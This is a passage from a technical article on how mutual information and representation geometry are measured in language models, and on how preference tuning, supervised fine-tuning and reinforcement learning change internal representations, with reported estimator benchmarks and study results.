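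Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six models. They compared about 5 billion pairs of texts and found none. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, far above their collision threshold of one millionth. They then took ten texts with unusually similar representations, appended every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without finding a collision. They also found none when the weights were stored with 4 or 8 bits each.

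Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the text from the representations at every position in one layer. Each representation depends only on the token at its position and the tokens before it, so the algorithm can try candidate tokens until one reproduces the first representation, then do the same for the second, and so on. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Recovering a text from the last position's representation alone is possible in principle, but the researchers leave an efficient method to future work.

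*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers are invertible only on the inputs they actually receive, not in the strict mathematical sense. Computers also store numbers with limited precision, so a last-token representation with 4,096 activations of 16 bits has at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible texts than that once the length exceeds about 3,900 tokens, so some different texts must share a representation. Any real dataset contains only a tiny share of those texts, so we would still not expect to find two that do.

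### What this means for preference tuning

Suppose we draw a text at random from a preference dataset of 100,000 distinct texts. If every text has a different representation, the exact mutual information (MI) between text and representation is log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. This value is the same before and after preference tuning, and it would be the same in a model with random weights.

The MI between a representation and its preference label is equally uninformative. Within the dataset, it is always 1 bit, because each representation identifies its text and each text has one label. For new texts from the same source, it equals the MI between the text and the label, which depends on the texts and the annotators but not on the model.

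If the tuned model writes the texts itself, the MI between text and representation can change, but only because the entropy of the texts has changed. We can measure that change from the model's output probabilities alone. A claim that preference tuning compresses representations, or adds preference information to them, must therefore refer to something other than exact MI. There are three common alternatives.

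With added noise, the MI measures how many texts remain distinguishable at a chosen noise level, so it depends on the scale of the activations. A normally distributed activation with variance 1 shares 0.5 bits with its noisy copy if the noise also has variance 1. Multiplying the activation by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but with the same noise the MI rises to 3.3 bits. This scale dependence is less of a problem when the noise is part of the model, as in the InfoRM reward model, because the model then has to work with the noisy values.

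Measuring MI at finite resolution means replacing exact activations with bins or clusters. The MI then measures how widely the texts spread over them. In a large layer, binning each neuron separately is usually too fine to detect anything. Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per neuron in an image classifier, and the measured MI still stayed close to its maximum, the logarithm of the number of images (10,000), in every layer. In a layer with 4,096 activations, the signs alone can combine in 2^4,096 ways. Researchers who study language models therefore have to group or simplify the representations first, and the result depends on how they do it.

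A restricted reader, such as a linear probe, can measure usable information. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1 at random, and a response is chosen whenever they match. No straight line separates the two matching combinations from the other two, so a linear probe on these activations can classify at most three of the four correctly. If the next layer multiplies the activations, a linear probe on the product is always right.

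Researchers normally measure usable information by average log-probability, which penalizes confident mistakes. By that measure, the best linear probe on the original pair extracts zero bits, because it gives each label a probability of one half for every combination, while the probe on the product extracts the full bit. The exact mutual information with the label is 1 bit in both layers. Preference tuning can change usable information, but by how much depends on which probes we allow.

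### How much reaches the output?

A language model must eventually reduce its representations to a choice of token, so we might expect irrelevant information to disappear by then. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models that accept images and text. They showed each model a picture and asked it to answer in one word whether the picture contained some object, such as a blue cylinder. They then trained probes to predict other facts about the picture from the model's hidden states and from its logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens.

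The table shows the accuracy of linear probes for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on computer-generated scenes. The larger set of logits has two per layer, which gives each of the three models between 66 and 82.

| Property | Chance | Top two logits | Two logits per layer | Best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color of the object | 12% | 14% | 85% | 85% |
| Shape of the object | 33% | 37% | 98% | 100% |
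| Size of the object | 50% | 56% | 81% | 89% |
| Type of image distortion | 33% | 37% | 98% | 100% |

The top two logits, which correspond to "yes" and "no", revealed little. The paper describes the image distortion as highly predictable from them, but accuracy across the three models was only 37% to 51%. A few dozen more logits revealed almost as much about the object as the hidden states did, including properties not mentioned in the question. They retained less of the information about the rest of the scene. Probes that estimated the number of other objects were off by 0.6 on average with hidden states, 1.3 with the larger set of logits and 1.8 with the top two, compared with a baseline of 2.0.

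These results count against the idea that a model keeps only the information needed for its answer. They don't show how much information the top two logits contain, because a linear probe recovers only information that can be decoded linearly. Two real numbers could in principle identify every picture in the dataset if we read them precisely enough. The study also didn't include the models' pre-tuning versions, so it doesn't show whether preference tuning makes the outputs more or less revealing.

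It is also unclear what an ideal language model should discard. The bottleneck needs a fixed target, but Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model must handle many tasks that nobody specified in advance. The size of a cylinder, for example, may be irrelevant to one question but the subject of the next. The preference label would be an even worse target, because a layer that kept only whether a response was good or bad would be useless for writing the response.

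## Can mutual information be measured inside a language model?

The formula for mutual information (MI) requires probabilities, but researchers usually have only samples, such as a few thousand texts with their representations and preference labels. The difficulty of estimating MI from samples depends heavily on how large the MI is. A long text and its representation can share hundreds of nats, while a representation and a preference label share at most log 2, or 0.693 nats.

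### Bins and neighbors

Binning, the method used in the first information bottleneck experiments, works only if most occupied bins contain several samples, but the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dividing each of 10 activations into four ranges gives about a million bins. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman note in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) that traditional methods often fail when the two variables together have more than about 10 dimensions.

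Sparse bins make the estimate too high. Suppose we label 1,000 responses by flipping a coin, so the true MI between representation and label is zero. If each representation lands in its own bin, the bin determines the label within the sample, and the estimate is close to 0.693 nats. Coarser bins reduce this error but can hide a real dependence. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) uses a soft-entropy estimator and bases its broad comparison of language models on single tokens and pairs of tokens, because sparse data make estimates for longer sequences less reliable.

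Nearest-neighbor estimators use distances between samples instead of bins. When two variables depend on each other, their joint samples concentrate in part of the space, so neighbors are closer than they would be if the variables were independent. But in many dimensions, even the nearest neighbor is usually far away, so its distance is a poor measure of the local density.

### Training a critic

Variational bounds avoid estimating densities by training a critic on matching and mismatched pairs. For the NWJ bound, which InfoPO uses, the best critic is log r, where r is how many times more often a pair occurs together than it would if the variables were independent. The estimate is then

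average of log r over matching pairs − average of r over mismatched pairs + 1.

With unlimited data, the average of r over mismatched pairs is exactly 1, so the last two terms cancel, but with a finite sample they can differ greatly. Suppose X is one of a million equally likely messages and Y is an exact copy, so the MI is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. For a mismatched pair, r is a million if the two messages happen to be the same and zero otherwise. A sample of 10,000 mismatched pairs usually contains no such coincidence, and the estimate is 14.8 nats. About one sample in 100 contains a single coincidence, and the estimate is −85 nats.

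Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that this problem grows exponentially with the MI. Even with a perfect critic, the variance of the NWJ estimate from n mismatched pairs is at least

(e^I − 1) / n,

where I is the true MI in nats. In the example, this gives a standard deviation of 10 nats. The same limit applies, for large n, to MINE, which trains a neural network as the critic in the Donsker–Varadhan bound. Song and Ermon's own estimator, SMILE, caps the critic's values on mismatched pairs. This reduces the variance but adds bias, and the result can exceed the true MI.

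InfoNCE is steadier, but it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates it compares. With 128 candidates the limit is 4.85 nats, and measuring 13.8 nats would take at least a million candidates. The limit also affects what a model learns when InfoNCE is the training objective. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of predicting the next frame of a video. A model that tracks only a few objects can already distinguish the true frame from a random sample of others, so it gains little by tracking the rest.

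In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2020) compared MI estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional normal vectors with known MI. They trained each estimator for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 pairs. The table gives the results in nats.

| True MI | Donsker–Varadhan | NWJ | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.72 | 1.99 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
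| 18.41 | 10.27 | 9.25 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 61.96 | 50.46 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

These are best-case figures, because McAllester and Stratos tuned every estimator's settings to bring its final estimate close to the true value. Their own method, shown in the last column, fits one probability model to X alone and another to X given Y, then subtracts the second model's average loss from the first's. The models here were normal distributions, the correct form, but logistic distributions did just as well.

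Each average loss is an upper limit on an entropy, but the difference between two such losses can overestimate or underestimate MI. McAllester and Stratos also applied the method to text, using language and translation models. They estimated 120 bits of MI between related news articles and 55 bits between English sentences and their German translations. For shuffled pairs, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits, although true MI is never negative.

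When the true MI is unknown, we can still check whether an estimator has the basic properties of MI. Song and Ermon estimated the MI between an image and a copy with the lower rows hidden, then repeated this with two independent images side by side, which should double the MI. When much of each image was visible, the critic-based estimates hardly rose. A method that modeled the distributions directly passed this test but failed others. For example, it didn't give zero for independent variables. No estimator passed every test. Song and Ermon conclude that methods trained on these estimates may succeed for reasons other than MI.

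### How much can a sample guarantee?

McAllester and Stratos also prove a limit that applies to every estimator. Consider any procedure that takes N samples and returns a number. Suppose that, whatever distribution the samples come from, this number is a valid lower bound on the MI with probability at least 99%. Then for N of at least 50, the number is, with probability at least 96%, no more than

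2 ln N + 5 nats.

With 10,000 samples, the limit is about 23 nats. Guaranteeing 100 nats would take about e^47.5 samples, or 4 × 10^20.

The proof uses the fact that MI can't exceed entropy, so a guaranteed lower bound on MI is also one on entropy. Suppose we draw 10,000 texts and all of them are different. They could come from an endless supply of texts or from a list of 10 billion equally likely ones. A sample of this size from the list would contain a repeat only about one time in 200, so we can barely distinguish the two sources. The entropy of the list is only 23 nats, so a lower bound computed from this sample can't exceed 23 nats if it must hold for both sources. McAllester and Stratos extend this to any distribution by replacing its rarest values with a limited number of equally likely ones.

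The theorem limits only what a method can guarantee. A method that assumes something about the distribution can still estimate a large MI closely, as the difference of entropies did, but its accuracy depends on that assumption. An earlier proof seemed to show that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in it.

For language models, the limit matters most for claims about how much of a text a layer retains. With 10,000 prompts, no distribution-free method could guarantee that a noisy or binned representation retains 50 nats of information about them. The limit matters less for preference information, because a preference label can carry at most 0.693 nats and the limit is 12.8 nats even at N = 50.

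A balanced preference label also removes the variance problem. The ratio r is then the probability of the label given the representation, divided by one half, so it never exceeds 2. With a perfect critic, the average of r over 10,000 mismatched pairs has a standard deviation of at most 0.01. The remaining difficulty is finding a good critic when the representation has thousands of activations.

### When the dependence is simple underneath

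Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that critics can estimate MI in many dimensions if a few hidden variables account for the dependence. They generated pairs of 500-dimensional vectors from 10 hidden variables, using fixed random networks to scramble the relation. Their protocol recovered the true MI of 4 bits almost exactly from only 256 pairs.

The protocol stops training when the estimate on held-out data peaks and reports the estimate on the training data at that point. It then splits the data into smaller and smaller subsets, repeats the estimate on each, and extrapolates to an infinite sample. It also increases the size of the critic's internal representation until the estimate levels off. If the estimates don't follow a straight line as the subsets shrink, the protocol reports failure, a warning that most estimators don't give.

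With 100 hidden variables instead of 10, estimates from about 100,000 samples recovered only part of the 4 bits of MI. The estimate was also far too low with 500 hidden variables, because each one carries just 0.008 bits, which is too little to detect. When the true MI was 8 bits, InfoNCE with batches of 128 stopped near its ceiling of 7 bits, and SMILE greatly overestimated the MI as the sample grew. A version of SMILE that added noise and a KL penalty to the critic's representations stayed accurate.

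Images gave similar results. In one test, each pair consisted of two different images of the same handwritten digit, one of them covered in noise, so the true MI was log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. From 16,384 pairs, the protocol estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. For small color photographs, estimates from a network trained from scratch were still rising at around 100,000 samples. The estimates leveled off quickly with a frozen, pretrained image network in front of the critic.

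In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) also found that compressing the data first makes a large difference. They compared nearest-neighbor estimators, critics and MINDE, an estimator based on diffusion models, and concluded that there is "no universal winner". Nearest-neighbor methods were more accurate than critics and needed much less computation when each variable had one to three dimensions.

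Foresti and colleagues created image data with a known MI by pairing pictures from the same class. On raw handwritten digits with a true MI of 2.3 nats, the Donsker–Varadhan estimate was off by 0.40 nats and the NWJ estimate by 1.36. On CIFAR-10 photographs that a trained network had compressed to 16 numbers each, the errors were 0.01 and 0.02 nats. Critics also estimated MI well from 512 numbers per photograph, but they failed completely on the raw photographs. Critics might work as well on a language model's representations as on these compressed photographs, but only if the preference signal is similarly easy to separate from everything else.

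MINDE avoided the critics' ceiling, but its estimates depended on how the data were distributed. With 64 dimensions per variable and a true MI of 128 nats, it estimated about 100 nats when the variables were normally distributed. When Foresti and colleagues applied an invertible transformation that made each coordinate uniform, the estimate fell to about 50 nats, although the true MI was unchanged. An estimated MI can therefore change just because a model has rescaled its activations unevenly.

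### A test in 4,096 dimensions

Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi published the audit *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* in November 2026 after one of their own results failed to replicate. They had used critics to study protein language models, which are trained on amino acid sequences instead of text. In their first run, one model's later layers appeared to lose more information about interactions among several mutations than about simpler effects. When they reran the experiment with the same code, data and random seeds, the difference shrank from −0.107 to −0.017.

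Individual estimates varied even more. For one layer and one group of mutations, the two runs gave −0.064 and 0.623 nats. When the researchers reran the same code on two machines with different graphics processors, one machine reproduced the first value exactly and the other reproduced the second. The machines also differed in other ways, so the processors may not be the cause.

To test accuracy, the researchers created synthetic vectors with 4,096 and 5,120 dimensions, matching two other protein models. Each vector had independent standard normal noise in every coordinate, plus a signal g · E along one fixed direction, where E is a standard normal variable. The MI between the vector and E is ½ ln(1 + g²), or 0.347 nats at g = 1 and 0.589 nats at g = 1.5. The critics had 7,352 examples for training, 245 for validation and 613 for testing. The table shows the estimates in nats, averaged over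 three repetitions.

| Estimator | 4,096 dimensions, true MI 0.347 | 4,096 dimensions, true MI 0.589 | 5,120 dimensions, true MI 0.347 | 5,120 dimensions, true MI 0.589 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donsker–Varadhan | 0.043 | 0.140 | 0.040 | 0.118 |
| Donsker–Varadhan, both terms capped | 0.035 | 0.170 | 0.049 | 0.130 |
| SMILE | 0.039 | 0.151 | 0.044 | 0.118 |
| Critic given the true direction | 0.327 | 0.582 | 0.375 | 0.550 |

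The ordinary critics recovered only 10% to 14% of the smaller MI and 20% to 29% of the larger. A preference label could have either of these true MI values, and the vectors were as wide as the representations of many language models. The estimates were stable across random seeds and ranked the two signals correctly, so comparing runs would not have revealed the error.

A lack of data doesn't fully explain the failure. Multiplying each training vector by its value of E and averaging the results gives g times the true direction plus random noise, which in 4,096 dimensions has length about √(4,096/7,352), or 0.75. Projecting new vectors onto this estimated direction should retain about 0.25 nats of the original 0.347, and 0.52 nats of the original 0.589. A simple linear method can therefore find most of a signal that flexible critics largely miss. Its advantage is that it assumes the signal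 is linear, which is true here but may not be true of preferences.

On real protein representations, the researchers got more reproducible results with ridge regression, a linear method with a single exact solution for a given dataset and penalty. In the model from the original study, it explained 82% to 98% of the variation in mutation effects on held-out data, depending on how many mutations interacted. When using critics, they recommend shuffling the data to see what the estimator returns without any dependence, repeating every result with at least three seeds and separate runs, and trying more than one way of choosing mismatched pairs. That last choice alone changed their estimates by around 30%.

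### What a probe's loss guarantees

For preference labels, we can avoid mismatched pairs altogether. Train a linear probe to predict from the representation T whether a response was chosen or rejected, and measure its average logistic loss on fresh responses. If the two labels are equally common, the earlier argument about classifiers gives

I(T; C) ≥ log 2 − loss.

A better probe gives a tighter bound. Unlike the average of r in the NWJ bound, the loss doesn't depend on rare, enormous values. McAllester and Stratos show that if the loss on any one example lies between 0 and F, the measured average is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

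F · √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

of the true one. Suppose the probe never gives either label a probability below 1%, so F is 4.6 nats. With 10,000 fresh responses, one from each preference pair, the error is at most 0.063 nats at 95% confidence. A measured loss of 0.55 nats would then guarantee at least 0.08 nats of MI.

A loss near 0.693 gives a lower bound near zero, but the representation may still contain preference information. The probe may be too simple to extract it, or may have had too few training examples. The true MI with the label is the same in every layer of a deterministic model that keeps texts distinct, so a higher bound in one layer means that the label is easier for the probe to predict there.

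### Information for a particular reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this dependence on the reader into a definition. Choose a family V of allowed readers, such as all linear probes. Let H_V(C | T) be the lowest average loss that any of them can achieve when predicting C from T, and let H_V(C) be the lowest they can achieve without seeing T. The usable information is

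I_V(T → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | T).

The family V must include readers that ignore T, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible reader, usable information equals ordinary MI. For a preference label, usable information under a smaller family can never exceed ordinary MI, provided the family can predict the label's overall frequency.

Processing can increase usable information, as in Xu and colleagues' example of encrypted messages. If the public key is known, decrypting a message doesn't change its MI with the message's topic. But a reader with ordinary language skills can learn the topic only from the decrypted text, so decryption raises the usable information from almost zero. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that this increase doesn't violate the data processing inequality.

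Unlike ordinary MI, usable information is asymmetric. I_V(X → Y) can be much larger than I_V(Y → X) when Y is easy to compute from X but the computation is practically impossible to reverse.

The choice of readers can determine the result, as in the earlier example of two matching activations, where a linear probe extracted nothing. Comparing models before and after tuning therefore requires the same family of readers, the same examples and the same training procedure.

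For numerical targets, usable information can depend on the units. Xu and colleagues show that if the readers are linear regressions with a fixed noise level, usable information equals the share of variance explained times the target's variance. Doubling every reward score would then quadruple the usable information about the scores without changing the true MI.

This quantity depends on the choice of reader, but we can estimate it reliably. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error is small when the family of readers is simple relative to the number of samples, N. For bounded linear readers, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A family that is too simple will miss real statistical dependence, while one that is too flexible can overfit.

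We can also measure how much usable information a representation adds beyond a variable we already know, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls usable conditional information. This helps when studying preferences, because length alone often predicts which response annotators choose. Suppose the best probe has a loss of 0.62 nats when it sees only the response's length, and 0.55 nats when it also sees the representation. The representation then adds 0.07 nats that this kind of probe can use, about half of the 0.14 nats we would get by comparing the 0.55 loss with random guessing.

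## How does preference tuning change the information in representations?

Tuning normally leaves the exact mutual information (MI) between a text and its representation unchanged, so studies that compare a model before and after tuning must use coarser measures. *Learning is Forgetting*, by researchers at Princeton University and the AI company Cohere, estimates how much the direction of a representation reveals about a label. Other studies measure how evenly representations spread over the available directions. One of these quantities can rise while the other falls in the same model. Two studies that measure spread by effective rank also report conflicting effects of supervised fine-tuning.

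### From activations to an entropy

*Learning is Forgetting* uses soft entropy, a method Conklin introduced in the thesis *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025). It is more efficient than binning every activation separately, which takes too much memory in a large language model, or clustering, which requires a second pass through the data.

The method first rescales each token's activation vector to length 1, so that only its direction remains. It then draws 100 random reference vectors, also of length 1. For each token, it computes the cosine between the token's vector and every reference vector, divides the cosines by a temperature, and applies a softmax. This gives 100 weights that add to 1, with the largest weights on the reference vectors closest in direction. With three reference vectors, cosines of 0.03, 0.01 and −0.02, and a temperature of 0.01, the weights would be 88%, 12% and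 under 1%.

Averaging the weights over all tokens gives a distribution over the reference points. Its entropy is high if the tokens point in many directions and low if they cluster. The method divides this entropy by log 100, so that the maximum is 1, and averages the result over layers to get H(T). To estimate the MI with a label C, it repeats the calculation on the tokens that have each value of the label:

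I(T; C) = H(T) − Σ P(c) · H(T | C = c).

Suppose there are only two reference points and equal numbers of tokens from chosen and rejected responses. Tokens from chosen responses put 60% of their weight on the first point, and tokens from rejected responses put 60% on the second. Across all tokens, the weight is split evenly, so the entropy is 1 bit. Within each group, the entropy is 0.971 bits, so the MI is the difference, 0.029 bits.

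The temperature controls how strongly a representation's weight concentrates on the nearest reference points. Cosines between random vectors shrink as the number of dimensions d grows, so a fixed temperature would make wide models look more uniform than narrow ones. The researchers therefore set it to about 1/√(2d · log 100), or 0.005 for a layer with 4,096 activations. Roughly half of a representation's weight then goes to the nearest reference point.

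In each layer, we can interpret the result as the MI between the label and a randomly drawn reference point, divided by log 100. We draw one point for each token, using the token's weights as probabilities. The drawn point depends on the label only through the representation, so by the data processing inequality, this MI can't exceed the exact MI between the label and the representation, apart from sampling error. For a two-way label, it also can't exceed log 2, so preference information is at most about 0.15 after dividing by log 100.

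### Three quantities and 47 models

*Learning is Forgetting* applies this method to three kinds of label. Complexity is the MI between a token's representation and the input up to that token. Expressivity is the MI between the representation and the text that follows. Preference information is the MI between the representation and the label "chosen" or "rejected". The paper estimates the first two from 10,000 samples of C4, a broad crawl of the web, and the third from 10,000 samples of the public Tülu preference data.

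Because data on long contexts are sparse, the researchers replaced the full input and continuation with stretches of one to four tokens. They call the ratio of expressivity to complexity "optimality" and treat a ratio of 1 as the information bottleneck's limit. The data processing inequality would guarantee this limit if the representation depended only on the tokens used to measure complexity, but the representation also depends on earlier tokens. For example, if the current token is always "the" and an earlier word determines both the representation and the next word, single-token complexity is zero while expressivity is positive. A ratio near 1 is therefore weaker evidence of an optimal code than the term "optimality" implies.

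During the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, expressivity rose first, and then complexity fell as the model approached the limit. A 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase but never got close to the limit. The paper's description of training as compression is based mainly on these pretraining curves.

The researchers then compared 47 finished models from six families. The table shows the rank correlation between each quantity and the models' average performance on six benchmarks. The quantities were measured at the single-token level where this applies.

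| Quantity | Correlation with benchmark performance |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
| Optimality | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Preference information also predicted scores on IFEval, a test of precise instruction following (correlation 0.39), but optimality did not (0.07).

In a separate comparison, researchers examined models before and after post-training. In the Llama family, post-trained models consistently had more preference information than their pretrained counterparts. Gemma 3 models showed the same increase, but earlier Gemma models showed no significant pattern. Complexity changed little. The researchers conclude that pretraining creates the broad compression and post-training changes which information it contains.

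### What the correlation can support

A correlation of 0.76 across models doesn't show that tuning works by adding preference information. A likely alternative explanation, which the paper raises, is that the Tülu data often favor the more correct or relevant answer, as well as the one people find more pleasant. A model that is good at mathematics will probably represent correct and incorrect solutions differently, and it will also score well on mathematics benchmarks. General ability would then raise both preference information and benchmark scores, even in a model without preference tuning. This might explain why preference information correlates more strongly with the six-benchmark average than with instruction following, which is closer to what post-training is meant to improve.

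The researchers also computed correlations that adjust for parameter count, but models of the same size can differ greatly in their training data. Models from one family share much of their data and design, so the 47 models provide less evidence than 47 independent ones would. A more informative test would be whether the base models that gain the most preference information in tuning also improve the most on benchmarks.

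The Llama and Gemma comparison comes closer to this because it matches models with their own earlier versions. But each comparison covers all training between pretraining and the final release, including both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, and either could have produced the increase.

The paper's appendices don't control for response length, style or overlap between the Tülu data and the models' training data. Length alone can produce a large estimate because the method pools individual tokens. Suppose chosen responses have 200 tokens, rejected ones have 100, and a token's direction indicates only whether it comes after the hundredth position. Every token after that position belongs to a chosen response, and the earlier tokens are split evenly between chosen and rejected responses. The MI is then 0.17 nats, even though the representations contain no information about quality.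 Post-training could raise the estimate by making position or formatting easier to detect in the representations. If a developer trained on some of the same Tülu pairs, the model may also separate those pairs better than new ones.

The soft-entropy estimate uses only the directions of representations, so it can also rise just because a vector they all share gets shorter. Suppose every representation is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and a perpendicular part of length 1 that varies between texts. The varying part turns the representation by only about 6 degrees. If tuning shrinks the shared vector to length 1, the same varying part turns it by 45 degrees, and the estimate can rise sharply. A linear probe would do equally well before and after, because adding a constant vector to every representation doesn't affect the probe's performance.

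The researchers claim only to compare models on the same data, not to measure the true entropy of a model's representations. When they halved the number of reference points, the pretraining curves kept their shape but the mutual information values changed. They did not report this check for preference information, where the difference between a base model and its tuned version could be small.

### Counting directions instead

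Effective rank avoids labels altogether. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, gave each model 15,000 texts from the web and recorded the last layer's representation of each text's final token. They computed the covariance matrix of these representations, whose eigenvalues are the variances along its principal directions. If p_i is direction i's share of the total variance,

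effective rank = exp( −Σ p_i log p_i ).

Four directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 70% of the variance and the other three have 10% each, the effective rank is 2.6.

The exponent has the form of an entropy, but the p_i are shares of variance, not probabilities of texts or labels. MI also needs two variables, and this formula contains only one. We can't tell from effective rank whether a direction distinguishes good answers from bad ones or only long texts from short ones.

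Effective rank can also change when no information does because, like MI with added noise, it depends on the scale of the activations. If two independent activations both have variance 1, multiplying one by 10 and dividing the next layer's matching weights by 10 lowers the effective rank from 2 to 1.06. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the next layer undoes an invertible linear change to a layer, the model's behavior stays the same, and so do the results of any family of probes that can absorb the change, but the covariance spectrum can take almost any shape. In an actual transformer, normalization prevents most such changes, so effective rank is still a real property of the trained model, but it has to be measured separately from information.

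Most of what a language model needs to answer questions can lie in directions that contribute little variance to its representations. When Li, Agrawal and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 15.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

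### Up in DPO, down in reinforcement learning

The same study is one of the few to separate the stages of post-training. It followed Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model that the research institute AI2 built from Llama 3.1 by supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR.

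Li, Agrawal and colleagues explain the rise in effective rank during DPO by DPO's resemblance to contrastive learning with a single negative example. Contrastive methods for images also increase effective rank as they learn to separate matching from mismatched examples. But those methods compare representations directly, while DPO compares the probabilities of two responses. Supervised fine-tuning also raised effective rank without any rejected responses, so contrast isn't necessary for an increase.

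To see what the fall during RLVR meant for behavior, the researchers tested the models on competition mathematics problems from AMC-23. After 2,400 steps, the RLVR model beat the DPO model at pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. At pass@256, the DPO model and intermediate RLVR checkpoints did better than the final RLVR checkpoint.

The two measures emphasize different problems. The researchers sampled 512 answers per problem and calculated the chance that a random subset would contain at least one correct answer. If 2 of the 512 answers are correct, this chance is 6% for a subset of 16 and 75% for a subset of 256. So pass@256 depends heavily on rare solutions. RLVR can make these solutions rarer while improving the model's usual answers.

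Li, Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search for solutions. However, pass@256 depends on the model's output probabilities, which could have narrowed for reasons unrelated to the spectrum. The study measured effective rank on web text, not on attempts at these problems. In pretraining, effective rank was negatively correlated with accuracy on science questions, with coefficients between −0.62 and −0.89, so a higher value is not a general sign of ability. The researchers describe their findings as mainly correlational. They also link the expansion in supervised fine-tuning and DPO to poorer performance on unfamiliar data, but the supporting experiments varied the length of pretraining before supervised fine-tuning and didn't test DPO.

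### A chain of training stages

In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in supervised fine-tuning. They trained small models on one kind of data after another and tested them on the same 12,000 prompts and responses after each stage. They also gave each checkpoint a fixed amount of training on a new task to see how easily it could still learn. The table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with effective rank given as a fraction of the number of activations. Anisotropy is the average similarity in direction between representations.

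| Checkpoint | Effective rank | Anisotropy | Score on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.74 | 0.08 | 71.0 |
| After general instructions | 0.71 | 0.10 | 69.4 |
| After mathematics | 0.66 | 0.13 | 66.8 |
| After code | 0.63 | 0.15 | 64.9 |
| After safety training | 0.58 | 0.19 | 60.7 |
| After a general refresher | 0.64 | 0.14 | 65.2 |

Liu and colleagues argue that concentrated representations make later learning harder, because if a new task depends on a direction with little variance, the model needs more examples to find it or larger changes to amplify it. The table fits this account, but every stage also added more specialized training, which could have reduced both numbers independently. The refresher restored some effective rank and some ability to learn, but it consisted of general instructions, which could have helped with the new task directly. The paper describes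 a regression that would adjust for current performance and the amount of training, but reports no coefficients from it.

There is much less evidence on preference tuning. One of the planned training sequences ends with a DPO-style stage, but the tables have no row for a preference-tuned checkpoint. The paper states that preference tuning increases anisotropy because it widens the margin between chosen and rejected responses. But a model can widen that margin by changing how it converts representations into token probabilities, without making the representations more alike.

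Several differences could explain why one study found expansion during supervised fine-tuning and the other found contraction. Li, Agrawal and colleagues used the final token of ordinary web texts, while Liu and colleagues used tokens throughout prompts and responses from six domains. Fine-tuning could spread out a model's representations of web pages while making its representations of refusals more uniform. Li, Agrawal and colleagues also followed an 8-billion-parameter model through a broad training recipe. Liu and colleagues used smaller models and much narrower training stages, and usually trained small adapter matrices (LoRA) instead of all the weights.

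### Lost, ignored or compressed?

Even where representations contract, the model may retain all the information it had. Its later layers may have stopped using some of that information, or the information may account for less of the variance. Li, Zheng and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by training small networks on artificial token sequences, for which they could calculate exactly what information an ideal predictor would have.

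Two hidden variables generated each sequence. Pretraining encouraged the networks to track both, but the reward in later training depended on only one. To see what happened to information about the other variable, the researchers tested whether a linear probe could still recover it and measured how much of the activation variance it took up. They also tested whether it still affected the networks' decisions by comparing pairs of histories that differed only in that variable.

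The irrelevant variable's share of the variance fell under nearly all the objectives tested, sometimes by a factor of about a thousand. Yet the part of this information that helps to predict the next token stayed above 90% of its original recoverability in every transformer trained without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks unused weights. A spectral measure would have shown strong compression in these transformers, even though they had lost almost none of that information.

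Whether the network still used the information depended on the training method. After supervised fine-tuning, probes recovered this information 98% as well as before, but the irrelevant variable's effect on decisions fell to 15% of its original size. KL-penalized reinforcement learning with β = 1 reached the same reward and left the effect unchanged.

The difference arises because the optimal KL-penalized policy reweights the reference model's probabilities by reward alone, so the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded responses does not change. If that ratio depended on the irrelevant variable before tuning, it still does afterwards. DPO has the same optimum, and the DPO-trained networks closely reproduced the reference model's relative probabilities for equally rewarded answers.

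Near-total loss occurred only with strong weight decay over 50,000 steps, and only for information needed for neither the reward nor next-token prediction. Supervised fine-tuning under these conditions reduced the recoverability of that information to about 1% of its original level or less.

These networks had only a few layers, and their reward completely ignored one variable. Human preferences are rarely that indifferent to any feature of a response. But Li, Zheng and colleagues also report that in open language models, the structure of such hidden variables could still be recovered after post-training, even though the spectra of late layers contracted.

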